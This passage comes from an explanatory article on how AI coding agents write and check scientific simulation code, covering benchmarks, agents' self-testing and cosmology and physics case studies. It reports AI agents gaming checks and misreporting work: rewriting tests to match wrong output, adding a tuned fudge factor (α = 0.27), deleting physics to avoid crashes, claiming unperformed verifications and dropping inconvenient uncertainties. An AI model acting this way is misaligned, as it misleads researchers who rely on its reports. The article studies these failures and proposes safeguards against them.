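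Such misreadings were common. GPT-5.4's specification differed from the expert's in at least one item in 162 of the 220 cases, and the other two models that the researchers examined in this way were no better. Some of these differences may be reasonable choices where the request was vague. To see how much they mattered, the researchers corrected a growing share of them and repeated the repairs from the same starting files:

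| Model and method | No corrections | One third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, self-review | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4, checker's report | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, self-review | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, checker's report | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-review | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| GPT-6 Luna, checker's report | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.792 |

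"All" includes only the differences that the researchers could match to a single entry. For all three models, the report was behind self-review at first and ahead by the end. It caught up after a third of the corrections for GPT-5.4 and about two thirds for GPT-6 Luna.

The gains from the checker's report are modest, and a good specification can help more. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.754 after self-review when it worked from the complete expert specification, compared with 0.625 when it worked from its own. The checker's report added another 0.035. A researcher who has time for only one should probably write the specification.

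*MOOSEnger* (2026) reports a test of an AI agent built for MOOSE, using more precise requests. The agent wrote inputs for ten problems with manufactured solutions, and all ten matched the requested problem. One run still ended with an error, and another failed because its input had function names where MOOSE expected numbers. MOOSE exposes mistakes like these right away. Ten cases are few, and a request with a manufactured solution has to state its source term exactly, which leaves less room for misreading.

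### When the only goal is to make it run

In the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues describe how fixing a crash can create a specification error. An input file for a solid mechanics problem referred to a material property that it did not define. Asked to fix any problems, the model deleted the terms for the stress in the solid. This removed the undefined reference but left the file with no physics.

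The researchers also asked a model to prioritise producing inputs that ran for 20 problems with several interacting processes, simplifying the problems if necessary. The number of inputs that ran rose from four to 16. One of these was supposed to simulate a steel part that absorbs carbon while it is heated and then cools in oil, but it modelled temperature in a one-dimensional bar and left out the carbon. Because the model had permission to simplify, this is not an estimate of its normal behaviour. But a user who keeps asking for a version without errors creates a similar incentive, and should compare the list of terms before and after each repair.

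### A newcomer in front of a plausible result

The benchmarks compare finished files with a reference. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how such errors look to someone who is still building the model. A researcher with a background in electrical engineering and no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude to simulate a furnace in MOOSE. Methane flows over hot copper in the furnace and leaves a layer of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Requests for the whole model at once never produced a simulation that converged, so the researcher built it in six stages.

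The gas heats up by 970 degrees on its way in and expands about fourfold, so it gets thinner and moves faster. The equation for the methane has to follow the mass of the gas, which is its density times its speed:

∇·(ρuY)

ρ is the density, u is the velocity and Y is methane's share of the gas. Both assistants wrote ∇·(uY), which is correct for a gas of constant density. Without ρ, the equation calculates the flow as if the faster gas carried more material, and methane's share has to drop to compensate. In one simulation it fell to about 27 percent of its value at the inlet. Methane does disappear where graphene grows, so the drop looked like the result of a chemical reaction.

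A good test is to run the code with the chemistry turned off. With no reaction, methane's share should be the same everywhere, so any drop comes from the equation. Chiang and He wrote down such tests before each stage, because the researcher did not know enough to judge whether a result was plausible.

A second error was in the growth rate on the copper. Growth should slow as the surface fills, so the rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), where θ is the covered fraction, but Claude left it out. Together with other mistakes, including an inverted density formula, this made the surface fill about 200 times too fast. Over three revisions, Claude defended the results by comparing the speed of the reaction with the flow of gas. The argument used real physics, and a newcomer would have had trouble rejecting it. The researcher found the faults by checking each term of the code against published formulas.

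GPT also set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second. The correct value is 3.45, which anyone can calculate from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width. The wrong value remained through 13 further prompts because nothing in the later stages required anyone to look at it again.

Giving the models four explicit instructions from the literature, including the correct form of the methane equation, cut the number of prompts in the last stage by 91 percent for GPT and 64 percent for Claude, but both kinds of error still occurred. The percentages are a weak guide to how many prompts others would save, because they come from a single project and GPT changed version partway through. The account of how the errors stayed hidden is more useful, since each error has a definite cause and a simple test.

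### Finding out what the request left open

An expert would have told the assistants to include the density, but no request covers everything. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), from SINTEF Digital in Norway, observes that a description in ordinary language usually fits several simulations that are all physically valid but scientifically different. Its agent looks for the choices a request leaves open, then either makes each choice and records the assumption or asks the user.

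The paper also suggests a way to test a description. The researchers had an agent rebuild a known model several times from increasingly abstract descriptions and compared the results. Where the rebuilt models differ, the description has left something out. Before trusting a simulation, a researcher can similarly have an assistant set up the problem several times from the same request and compare the boundary conditions, coefficients and terms it chose. The differences show which details to add to the request, but they won't reveal a choice that the assistant gets wrong every time, such as the missing density in the furnace.

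## When the assistant writes its own tests

An agent that drafts a simulation usually also writes tests for it, runs them, and hands over the code once they pass. This self-verification can miss shared errors. If the agent misreads the specification, the misreading can end up in both the code and the answers the tests expect, and then the tests pass. Hamdi and colleagues measured how well models write code and how well they write tests, then examined 249 wrong programs that agents had tested and submitted anyway.

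### Two skills, scored separately

Their tasks extend FEM-Bench, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' set of finite element problems. The original has 33 tasks at the level of a first graduate course. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at writing code for them, solved 30 at least once in five attempts and 26 in all five. The extension has 17 harder tasks, including metal that deforms permanently, rubber-like materials, bending plates, joints that pull apart and vibrating structures. Each task describes in detail the equations, the numerical method and the order of the inputs and outputs, so the model has much less to guess than with a request in ordinary language. Some tasks come in several versions, which supply all, some or none of the smaller functions the program needs.

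The researchers ran each program on a fixed set of inputs and required its output to match that of a reference program on every input. They counted a test as successful only if it passed the reference program and failed every faulty version, none of which the model had seen.

A simple task from the original set shows why this is hard. The function calculates the stiffness of a beam, a table of numbers that relates the forces on the beam's ends to how far the ends move. A beam can resist bending more in one direction than another, as a plank bends more easily flat than on edge, and the faulty version swaps the two resistances. This gives the correct table for a beam turned on its side, so the table is still symmetric, as it should be, and still gives no force when the whole beam moves without bending. The faulty version would therefore pass tests of those general properties.

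To catch the swap, a tester can clamp one end of the beam, load the other and compare the movement with the formula

deflection = F L³ / (3 E I)

where F is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I the resistance of the cross-section in that direction. In the benchmark's own test, 100 newtons should move the tip by 0.0317 millimetres, but the faulty version gives 0.0212. The beam in the test must also have two different resistances. With a square cross-section, the swap changes nothing and the faulty version passes.

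### Good at code, worse at tests

Each of the 15 models wrote every program five times and every set of tests five times, without running anything. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
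| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra was the best tester. GPT-5.6 Luna came third in testing, although it got little more than half of the programs right. The two columns are scored differently, because a program is either right or wrong while a set of tests can earn partial credit. Comparing the rankings is therefore safer than comparing the percentages.

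The gap is wider on single tasks. Fable wrote a correct program for the bending of a thin plate in all five attempts when it had every helper function, but none of its tests for that task succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite result on the shape functions of the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates. It got the code wrong all five times, but all of its tests succeeded. Shape functions describe how a quantity varies across an element between its corners. Astra's tests probably succeeded because these functions must follow simple rules, such as equalling 1 at one corner and 0 at the others, which a tester can check without knowing the formula.

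These scores may overstate how well a model would test code on its own, because the researchers told it the name and purpose of each test to write. An agent working alone also has to decide what to test.

### Right once and right every time

One attempt per task says little about how far to rely on a model, so Hamdi and colleagues also report two measures based on three attempts. Pass@3 is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Pass³ is the probability that all three do. With c successes in five trials, the estimates for a task are

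Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In their example, a model succeeds in three trials out of five, a rate of 60 percent. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials. Only two trials failed, so every choice includes a success, and Pass@3 is 100 percent. Just one of the ten choices consists of three successes, so Pass³ is 10 percent.

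With five trials, the estimate for any one task is rough. If a model's true success rate were 60 percent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries would be about 94 percent, and its chance of succeeding all three times would be about 22 percent. Averaging over 17 tasks makes the overall scores steadier.

When errors are silent, a researcher who asks the assistant three times may have three plausible programs and no way to tell which is right. Pass@3 would be the measure to use if wrong programs always crashed, because the researcher could then keep the program that worked. Pass³ better reflects the situation of someone who relies on the same assistant for three parts of a project and needs all of them to be correct.

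The researchers then let six of the models run and revise their code. They used two kinds of agent. SimpleAgent, which they wrote themselves, can only run Python and submit an answer. OpenHands is a general coding agent that can also edit files, use the command line and browse the web. In preliminary runs some agents went looking for the reference programs, so the researchers isolated them from those files. Each cell below gives Pass@3 and then Pass³:

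| Model | Single attempt, no running | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% / 65.9% | 96.5% / 77.1% | 91.2% / 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% / 52.4% | 85.3% / 64.1% | 88.2% / 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% / 38.8% | 80.6% / 38.2% | 76.5% / 37.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% / 42.9% | 85.3% / 57.1% | 72.9% / 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% / 42.9% | 78.2% / 41.2% | 71.2% / 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% / 14.1% | 80.0% / 53.5% | 67.6% / 27.1% |

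Running the code helped the weakest model most. For GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2, it made an occasional success more likely but did not make them more consistent. Some results got worse. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five attempts without running anything, but with OpenHands it used up its budget in all five and never submitted an answer. OpenHands hit a budget limit in 83 of 510 runs, compared with nine for SimpleAgent. But Luna also fell from five successes to none on a vibration task, even though it submitted a program every time.

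Even the best of these combinations gets all three attempts right less than 80% of the time, and an agent presents a wrong program in much the same way as a correct one.

### How wrong code passed the agents' own tests

In the two agent settings, 249 runs ended with a wrong program. Every one of those agents had tested its code first. After reading more than 20 of the runs, Hamdi and colleagues drew up six kinds of self-verification failure, and language models then sorted all 249. A run can belong to several kinds:

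| Kind of failure | Runs (of 249) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties | 175 | 70.3% |
| Code and test shared an error | 71 | 28.5% |
| Agent altered the test to fit the result | 30 | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 15 | 6.0% |
| Test was too loose to fail | 11 | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for three-dimensional vibration only on a cube lined up with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. Finite element programs calculate on a standard cube and convert the results to each element's real shape. If that shape is also a cube, the conversion is trivial, so a mistake in it may have no effect. Testing a beam with a square cross-section can hide mistakes in the same way.

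GLM-5.2 tested more properties on the same task, but all of them were general. It confirmed that the stiffness table was symmetric and that the structure moved correctly as a rigid body, and took this as proof that the program was right. Its program also failed on the distorted mesh. In 137 of the 249 runs, the agent's tests were too few and too general.

Errors shared by the code and its tests are harder to catch by adding more tests. While writing a program for a metal that gets harder to deform as it stretches, Kimi K3 misread one of the material parameters and calculated its expected answers from the same misreading. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. More tests based on that misreading would have passed too.

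In a related task, Kimi K3's test had the correct expected value for the stress, but its program gave a different one. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's output. The test then passed, but the program was unchanged and failed three of five checks. Agents sometimes leave the test alone instead and add a fitted correction to the code.

The examples of the last two kinds come from GPT-5.6 Luna. In the same metal task, its program passed the tests Luna had written, but Luna then changed how the program updates permanent deformation and submitted the new version untested. The benchmark found a negative total for a quantity that can only grow. In the vibration task, Luna's tests allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that returned zero for everything would have passed. Luna's program failed all six checks.

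Submitting untested changes is the easiest of these to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission if the agent's most recent run ended without a crash, even if that run didn't use the submitted code. Requiring the submitted file to be the one that passed the tests would fix this.

The percentages are less reliable than the cases. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) labelled each run independently. They chose identical sets of labels for 104 runs, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. Agreement among the three, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88 on whether an agent had changed its code after testing, but only 0.61 on whether its tests covered too little.

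The labelling models also saw the reference program and which benchmark inputs had failed. With that knowledge, they could easily say that a test should have included a distorted mesh, and almost any wrong program that passed its tests could count as poorly covered. Nobody labelled the successful runs this way. Agents that wrote correct programs may have tested just as narrowly and been lucky or skilled, so we can't tell from the 73 percent how much wider testing would help. The 28.5 percent is stronger evidence, because a shared error is a definite fault in a test, not just a missing test. The models also agreed on it fairly well, at 0.73.

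### Tests written before and after the code

Because an assistant's code and tests can share errors, it may matter whether the assistant has seen the code when it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied this in a controlled experiment with five models on small, general Python problems. They had models solve each problem ten times and kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers. They then dropped programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and, for each problem, chose the remaining program whose fault was hardest to detect.

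They then asked for tests in two ways. In one, the conversation contained the faulty program as the model's own work, as it would in an ordinary session with a coding assistant. In the other, a new conversation contained only the problem description. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone caught 25 percent of the faults, while tests written after the model had been shown the faulty code caught 14 percent. All five models did worse when shown the code, by between 8 and 18 percentage points. In a separate comparison, models given both the code and the description did hardly better than models given only the code, which suggests that they made little use of the description when they also had the code. Asking the model to reason step by step, to summarise the code first or to question its own tests afterwards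 did not close the gap.

Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the difference. The tests written from the description caught more faults even though they often triggered the wrong behaviour less than the others did. The likely explanation is that a model shown the faulty program runs into the wrong behaviour and records it as the expected answer.

The experiment used short general problems and mostly small models, so the effect may be larger or smaller for simulation code. It still gives some empirical support to the advice of Bridgeford and colleagues to write tests before asking for code. It also suggests an easy precaution for researchers who don't write their own tests, which is to paste the specification without the code into a new conversation and ask for tests there. On one of the three problem sets, this worked better than showing the model the code,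 even when the description was deliberately vague.

Writing the tests in a new conversation removes only one source of error shared by the code and its tests. The same model may misread the same sentence again, and so may a different model, as independent human programmers sometimes do. Both GPT and Claude left the density out of the equation for the graphene furnace. The tests written from the description still missed three-quarters of the faults, which the researchers had chosen to be hard to find.

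### A tester that never sees the source

Hamdi and colleagues built this separation into an agent. One model, the coder, writes the program. Another, the tester, works from the same specification in a separate conversation, and can run a compiled copy of the program but does not get its source. The tester keeps the tests it writes from the specification, so each new version of the program is checked against the old tests as well as any new ones. It sends the coder the names of the failed tests and a written explanation, but not the tests themselves. The coder can run its own code at most three times before it has to hand over a version, and only the tester can approve the final submission.

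In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, without any helper functions, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹, which many people would take as proof that the code was correct. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected its calculation of the tangent, the slope that the solver follows towards the answer, four still failed.

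Astra then moved the whole boundary of the material by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with it, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in a shape function. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and the benchmark's own checks. The test that exposed the wrong derivative checked a general property and needed no known answer. Such tests are useful as long as the tester does not treat them as sufficient.

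The two models swapped roles in a second configuration, and each pairing tried every task five times:

| Configuration | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| Astra writes the code in one attempt | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Fable writes the code in one attempt | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The 88.8 percent is the highest Pass³ in the study, and the 85 runs behind it cost about $66 in total. But the experiment was exploratory and cannot show that the separation caused the improvement. Fable and Astra never ran as ordinary single agents, so the table compares a pair that could run and revise code with a model that could do neither. Running and revising code also made several other models more consistent. Hamdi and colleagues say a fair test would give a single agent and a pair the same computing budget.

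The gains are also uneven. With Fable as the coder, the number of correct programs rose only from 74 to 75 out of 85. With Astra as the coder it rose from 70 to 79, and all six remaining failures were on two tasks that require the shape functions of the Specht triangle. On those two tasks, neither pairing did clearly better than its coder had done in a single attempt:

| Task | Astra alone | Astra codes, Fable tests | Fable alone | Fable codes, Astra tests |
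|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specht shape functions | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Thin plate, no helper functions | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A tester approved every one of these failed programs, yet both models had scored 100 percent when the researchers asked them to write tests for the Specht functions. To earn those scores, the tests only had to reject the faulty versions that the researchers had prepared. A model that gets a difficult formula wrong probably makes a subtler mistake that still obeys the simple rules. Testing by a second agent therefore seems to help most when at least one of the two can work out the right answer. For a formula that neither model knows, the researcher needs a published value or another program to check against.

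### Models as reviewers of other people's work

The tester in these experiments had a complete specification and could run the program. Reviewing finished research is a less clearly defined task, and models have improved at it quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a benchmark from 2025, gave models 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported were real.

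Economics supplies a later measurement. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, test models on papers that estimate the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a law. They first wrote a classification of the errors that such papers can contain, called CRED, then measured how many known errors of those types each model detected:

| When | Share of errors found by the best models |
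|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 30% |
| February 2026 | about 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

Finding half of the errors also cost about 90 times less in September 2026 than a year earlier.

The 99 percent figure comes from papers with one error each, and detection gets worse when a paper has several. The models' confidence scores don't reliably indicate when they might be wrong, so a person can't use them to decide which papers to skip. The researchers had to use an older model to find out how many of the reported problems were real, because the one that reached 99 percent was not out when they chose a model.

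The AI checker's first large job was to review 1,000 policy papers that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project had produced with AI. According to a report in The Economist, quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, the checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, in some cases enough to invalidate the main result. Any false alarms would make these counts too high. Still, the results show that large numbers of papers that look finished can be wrong, and that models can find many of the mistakes in papers that other models wrote.

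*How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University. He asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial guidance from him. Four papers are a small sample, and the corrections may have been in some models' training data, which would make those models look better than they are. The two results may also differ because the tasks do. Checking a policy paper involves comparing its claims with its data, method and tables, and CRED lists the kinds of error to look for, whereas a flaw in a proof can be anywhere in the argument.

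Some errors in simulation code, such as a wrong unit or a boundary condition that contradicts the text, are like CRED errors, because a reviewer can find them by comparing two things on the page. Others, such as the term missing from the equation for the rod with varying conductivity, are more like Toda's errors, because a reviewer has to derive the equation to notice them. A high score on policy papers therefore does not carry over to simulations.

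Evidence on code itself is mixed. OpenAI reports that a model reviewing code catches a large share of known serious problems, even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. When the reviewer was given less computing, its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test contains only problems that people had already noticed, so it can't measure how many faults both people and the model miss.

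Running the code seems to help reviewers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's. According to Maier, the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Most of the studies concerned small and medium-sized language models, so a reviewer could repeat an experiment with little computing power. A simulation that needed thousands of processors is hard to rerun, but a reviewing agent can run the same program on a small problem with a known answer.

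## Code adjusted until it matches the reference

A program can match a reference result because someone tuned it to match. Suppose the code for the cooling rod uses half the correct diffusivity. After 1,000 seconds it gives 61.05 °C in the middle instead of 37.27 °C. Multiplying the output by 0.6105 makes the two agree, and a test at 1,000 seconds passes. But the patched program gives 22.75 °C at 2,000 seconds instead of the exact 13.89 °C, and 61.05 °C at the start instead of the specified 100 °C.

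The 0.6105 is a fitted correction, a number with no basis in the theory that was tuned until the output matched the reference. When an agent rewrites its test, as some did in Hamdi and colleagues' finite element tasks, the weaker test is visible. A fitted correction is harder to notice because the test and the reference are both sound. The best-documented case comes from the cosmology project CLAX-PT.

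### Rebuilding CLASS-PT

In spring 2026, the cosmologist Nguyen supervised Claude agents for 12 working days and 57 sessions while they wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. CLAX-PT builds on the solver that Mishra-Sharma had Claude write with CLASS as its reference. The reference for CLAX-PT was CLASS-PT, which has 14,000 lines of C.

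Nguyen set the supervision rules before the agents wrote any code. The agents worked from tests that compared each function with CLASS-PT's output. They also kept a shared log, because a new session has no memory of earlier ones. One rule prohibited "fudge factors", meaning corrections tuned only to make a test pass. Another required tests at several settings of the cosmological parameters, not just the standard one.

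Nguyen logged 15 issues and reports that the agents resolved ten of them alone. Typically, a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent traced it through the intermediate values and corrected its transcription. In one case, a step that needed logarithmically spaced points used evenly spaced ones. In another, a matrix had the wrong array order.

Nguyen sped up work on two more issues by noticing that a number was the wrong size. One was a stray factor of h³, where h is the expansion rate of the universe, about 0.7. The factor shrinks a curve to about a third of its height but leaves its shape unchanged, so comparing shapes doesn't reveal it.

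### Why tuning could not work

CLAX-PT has nine outputs, called spectra, each a curve of clustering strength against scale. After 24 sessions, the three spectra that describe the true positions of galaxies and matter were within 1 percent of CLASS-PT. The other six, which describe positions as measured in a survey, had errors of 8 to 86 percent. The agents spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, adding terms and changing integration rules, but each fix improved one spectrum and made another worse.

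The trouble was in how the program handled direction. Sound waves in the early universe left faint ripples in the clustering of galaxies, and the movement of matter since then has blurred them. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on how fast the galaxy is moving towards or away from us. In a survey, the ripples therefore look more blurred along the line of sight than across it. The theory describes the blurring with a damping factor e^(−Σ²k²), where k is larger for shorter waves and

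Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²) σᵥ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ_B²

Here μ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, f measures how fast structures grow, and σᵥ and σ_B are two blurring lengths. Σ² equals σᵥ² across the line of sight and (1 + f)²σᵥ² along it, which is almost three times as large if f is 0.7.

The agents' program assumed the same damping in every direction. The damping factor therefore comes outside the average over directions, leaving a polynomial in μ whose average is a fixed number. The average of μ², for example, is 1/3 at every scale, so the program can store such numbers in advance.

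When the damping depends on direction, the averages change with scale. A simplified damping of e^(−aμ²), where a grows with k², shows the effect:

| Waves | a | Average of μ², weighted by the damping |
|---|---|---|
| Very long | 0 | 0.333 |
| Shorter | 1 | 0.254 |
| Half as long again | 4 | 0.120 |

A program that stores one number for this average can match only one row, so if an agent tunes the number to 0.254, the other two rows are wrong. CLAX-PT stored many coefficients, but each was fixed in the same way, so no tuning could make all six spectra right at all scales.

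The agent had the information it needed. Early on it had mapped the CLASS-PT source and found two branches, a simple one with uniform damping and a complex one with damping that depends on direction. It chose the simple one, which was reasonable because the test settings did not need the other's geometric corrections. Later Nguyen asked the agent, without hinting at the answer, whether its code's structure could represent the physics at all. The agent defended its design and went back to adjusting coefficients.

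Nguyen broke the deadlock by telling the agent that the damping depends on direction, and proposed calculating the full spectrum at a set of directions and then averaging numerically. The agent recognised the second branch as the right model and implemented the redesign in one session. The largest errors in the six spectra fell to between 1 and 2 percent, and four of the six passed immediately.

### α = 0.27

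The two spectra that still failed were quadrupoles, which measure how clustering along the line of sight differs from clustering across it. The agent traced the remaining error to a formula that adds the damped ripples to the smooth part of the spectrum:

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple(k)

The agent added a number, α, to scale the correction in the second bracket, and tried values between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, the worst error across all nine spectra dropped below 1 percent. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change.

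CLASS-PT has no parameter α, and no derivation produces its value. The formula still used uniform damping, and α offset the resulting error at the one cosmology and redshift where the agent had tuned it. That error depends on f and the blurring lengths, which vary with cosmology and redshift, so a single value of α cannot cancel it everywhere.

The rule against fudge factors was already in place, but the agent did not flag α as a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen's tests at several cosmologies were also in place from the start, but Nguyen acknowledges that they did not catch α. The paper gives no error measurements for α = 0.27 at another cosmology, so the expectation that it would fail there rests on theory. The theoretical argument is strong, but it does not explain why the tests at several cosmologies missed the problem.

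Nguyen asked the agent whether the derivation or the CLASS-PT source explained α, and the agent confirmed that neither did. In a second check, setting α to 0 pushed the errors in the three real-position spectra above 1 percent. Those spectra have no preferred direction and had passed before α existed, so a number that fixed the quadrupoles should not have affected them. The value of α, 0.27, was apparently a compromise that kept every error just small enough to pass.

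The fix was to move the formula inside the loop over directions, so that it used Σ²(μ) like the rest of the program. It took three lines and no tuned numbers, and it replaced α 50 minutes after the agent had introduced it. The final errors against CLASS-PT were:

| Output | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Three spectra of real positions | 0.31% | 0.04% |
| Monopole (average over directions) | 0.59% | 0.40% |
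| Quadrupole | 0.89% | 0.50% |
| Hexadecapole (finer dependence on direction) | 1.43% | 0.37% |

The hexadecapole passes through zero, so Nguyen divided its errors by its largest value. All these figures come from the standard cosmology at one redshift, where the version with α = 0.27 had also kept its worst error under 1 percent. Accuracy at that setting is therefore no reason to prefer the corrected program, but it is still preferable because every number in it has a meaning.

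### How much one project can show

Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's ability. The project cannot establish this because it did not compare different rules or different models. It had one supervisor, one field and one kind of agent, and Nguyen did not test whether simply pointing the agent to the second branch of CLASS-PT would have worked as well as giving it the physical concept. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no cases in which the supervisor's intuition was worse than the agent's.

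The counts are uncertain. The log records each fix but not who proposed it, so the attribution relies largely on Nguyen's memory. A second classification of the same log agreed on who resolved the issue in 12 of 15 cases. According to the main text, the physicist noticed the stray h³, but the appendix lists it as the agent's own fix. The ten issues that the agent resolved alone also appear to include the introduction of α, which was not a real repair. That would leave nine.

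Other projects show the same pattern, though. *CAMB 2* (Lewis, 2026) describes a major update of CAMB, the other standard program beside CLASS, in which AI agents did almost all the new work. When a result missed its accuracy target, one agent reproduced the failure in a disposable copy and traced it to the responsible lines. A second wrote a patch, and a third, which could read the code but not change it, checked whether the patch made physical sense. The agents were good at finding a small change that made the tests pass, but some of those changes worked only by numerical coincidence. Lewis rejected them and had the agents search again, often for several rounds. He does not report how many patches failed in this way.

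Coding agents also treat symptoms instead of causes in ordinary software. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 programming tasks that needed only a simple fix but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten tasks they chose the wrong place for the change or misjudged how much code to change. In one, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it. The correct fix changed three lines in the code that saves the figure, but the agent changed four files that display it. Because these tasks were selected from failures, they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

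### A calculation by prompt alone

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes a similar case in which there was no program like CLASS-PT to copy. In December 2025 Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at a value of 3/4, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that holds there.

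After three days, Claude had a 20-page draft whose plots agreed with an established simulation program. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. Later he asked for a band showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve, and the resulting plot looked excellent.

The worst mistake was in the central formula, which Claude had taken from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was wrong, but Claude corrected it after a short prompt. As with CLAX-PT, the agent could do the right calculation once an expert had identified what was missing.

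Claude also had to be told which checks to run. Schwartz named the standard ones in his field, such as comparing with known limits. Claude ran each in about five minutes, and every one revealed mistakes. Schwartz estimates that a student who did not know how to do such a check might need two weeks. An expert who can name the checks can therefore verify a lot quickly, but without that knowledge the checks may not be run at all.

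Claude sometimes wrote that it had verified a result when it had not, and one "verification" document contained coefficients that did not appear in the paper. Schwartz added a written rule that Claude must show a calculation or say it doesn't know, but this helped only a little. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so he kept asking until it found no more. But if he pressed for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want, so repeated questioning can't safely replace checking the derivation.

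GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but Schwartz found terms that all three models had missed, including a stray log(4π). The finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), credits Claude with all the calculations. He estimates that the two-week project would have taken him three to five months without AI. He could check the work because he had deliberately chosen a problem that he could have solved himself.

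### Checking a tuned number

Some tuned numbers are legitimate. The theory behind CLAX-PT has free parameters that cosmologists fit to data, and each stands for a specific physical effect. Lewis deliberately tunes many numbers in CAMB so that calculations are only as accurate as they need to be. Unlike α, each of these numbers has a known purpose, and someone has measured what happens when it changes.

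One example is a limit on how fast part of the dark-energy equations can respond on very small scales, where the original equations force the program to take tiny steps. Lewis set the limit at 30, and trying 10, 100 and 300 changed the results by at most 0.004 percent. The program's results also agreed to about 0.001 percent with a much more precise solution of the original equations. If α had been a setting of this kind, changing it would have barely affected the results.

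Nguyen recommends automating this check. Before an agent can commit a new tuned number, the program would set it to each end of its range and rerun the tests. A change in the output does not by itself show that the number is wrong, since changing a correct diffusivity also changes the output. The useful information is which outputs change and whether they should change according to the theory.

The tests should also cover settings far from the one used for tuning. Lewis runs CAMB on more than a hundred configurations, which vary the curvature of space, the masses of neutrinos and the behaviour of dark energy, among other things. The patched rod program would fail if a test also checked its output for a second point in time.

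Someone also has to ask what each number means. Nguyen's agent answered correctly when asked about α but did not raise the question itself, so asking could be a fixed step after every new parameter. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for programming in general. It describes agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then settle for one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. In its method, the agent lists its choices and reasons without judging them, so that someone else can.

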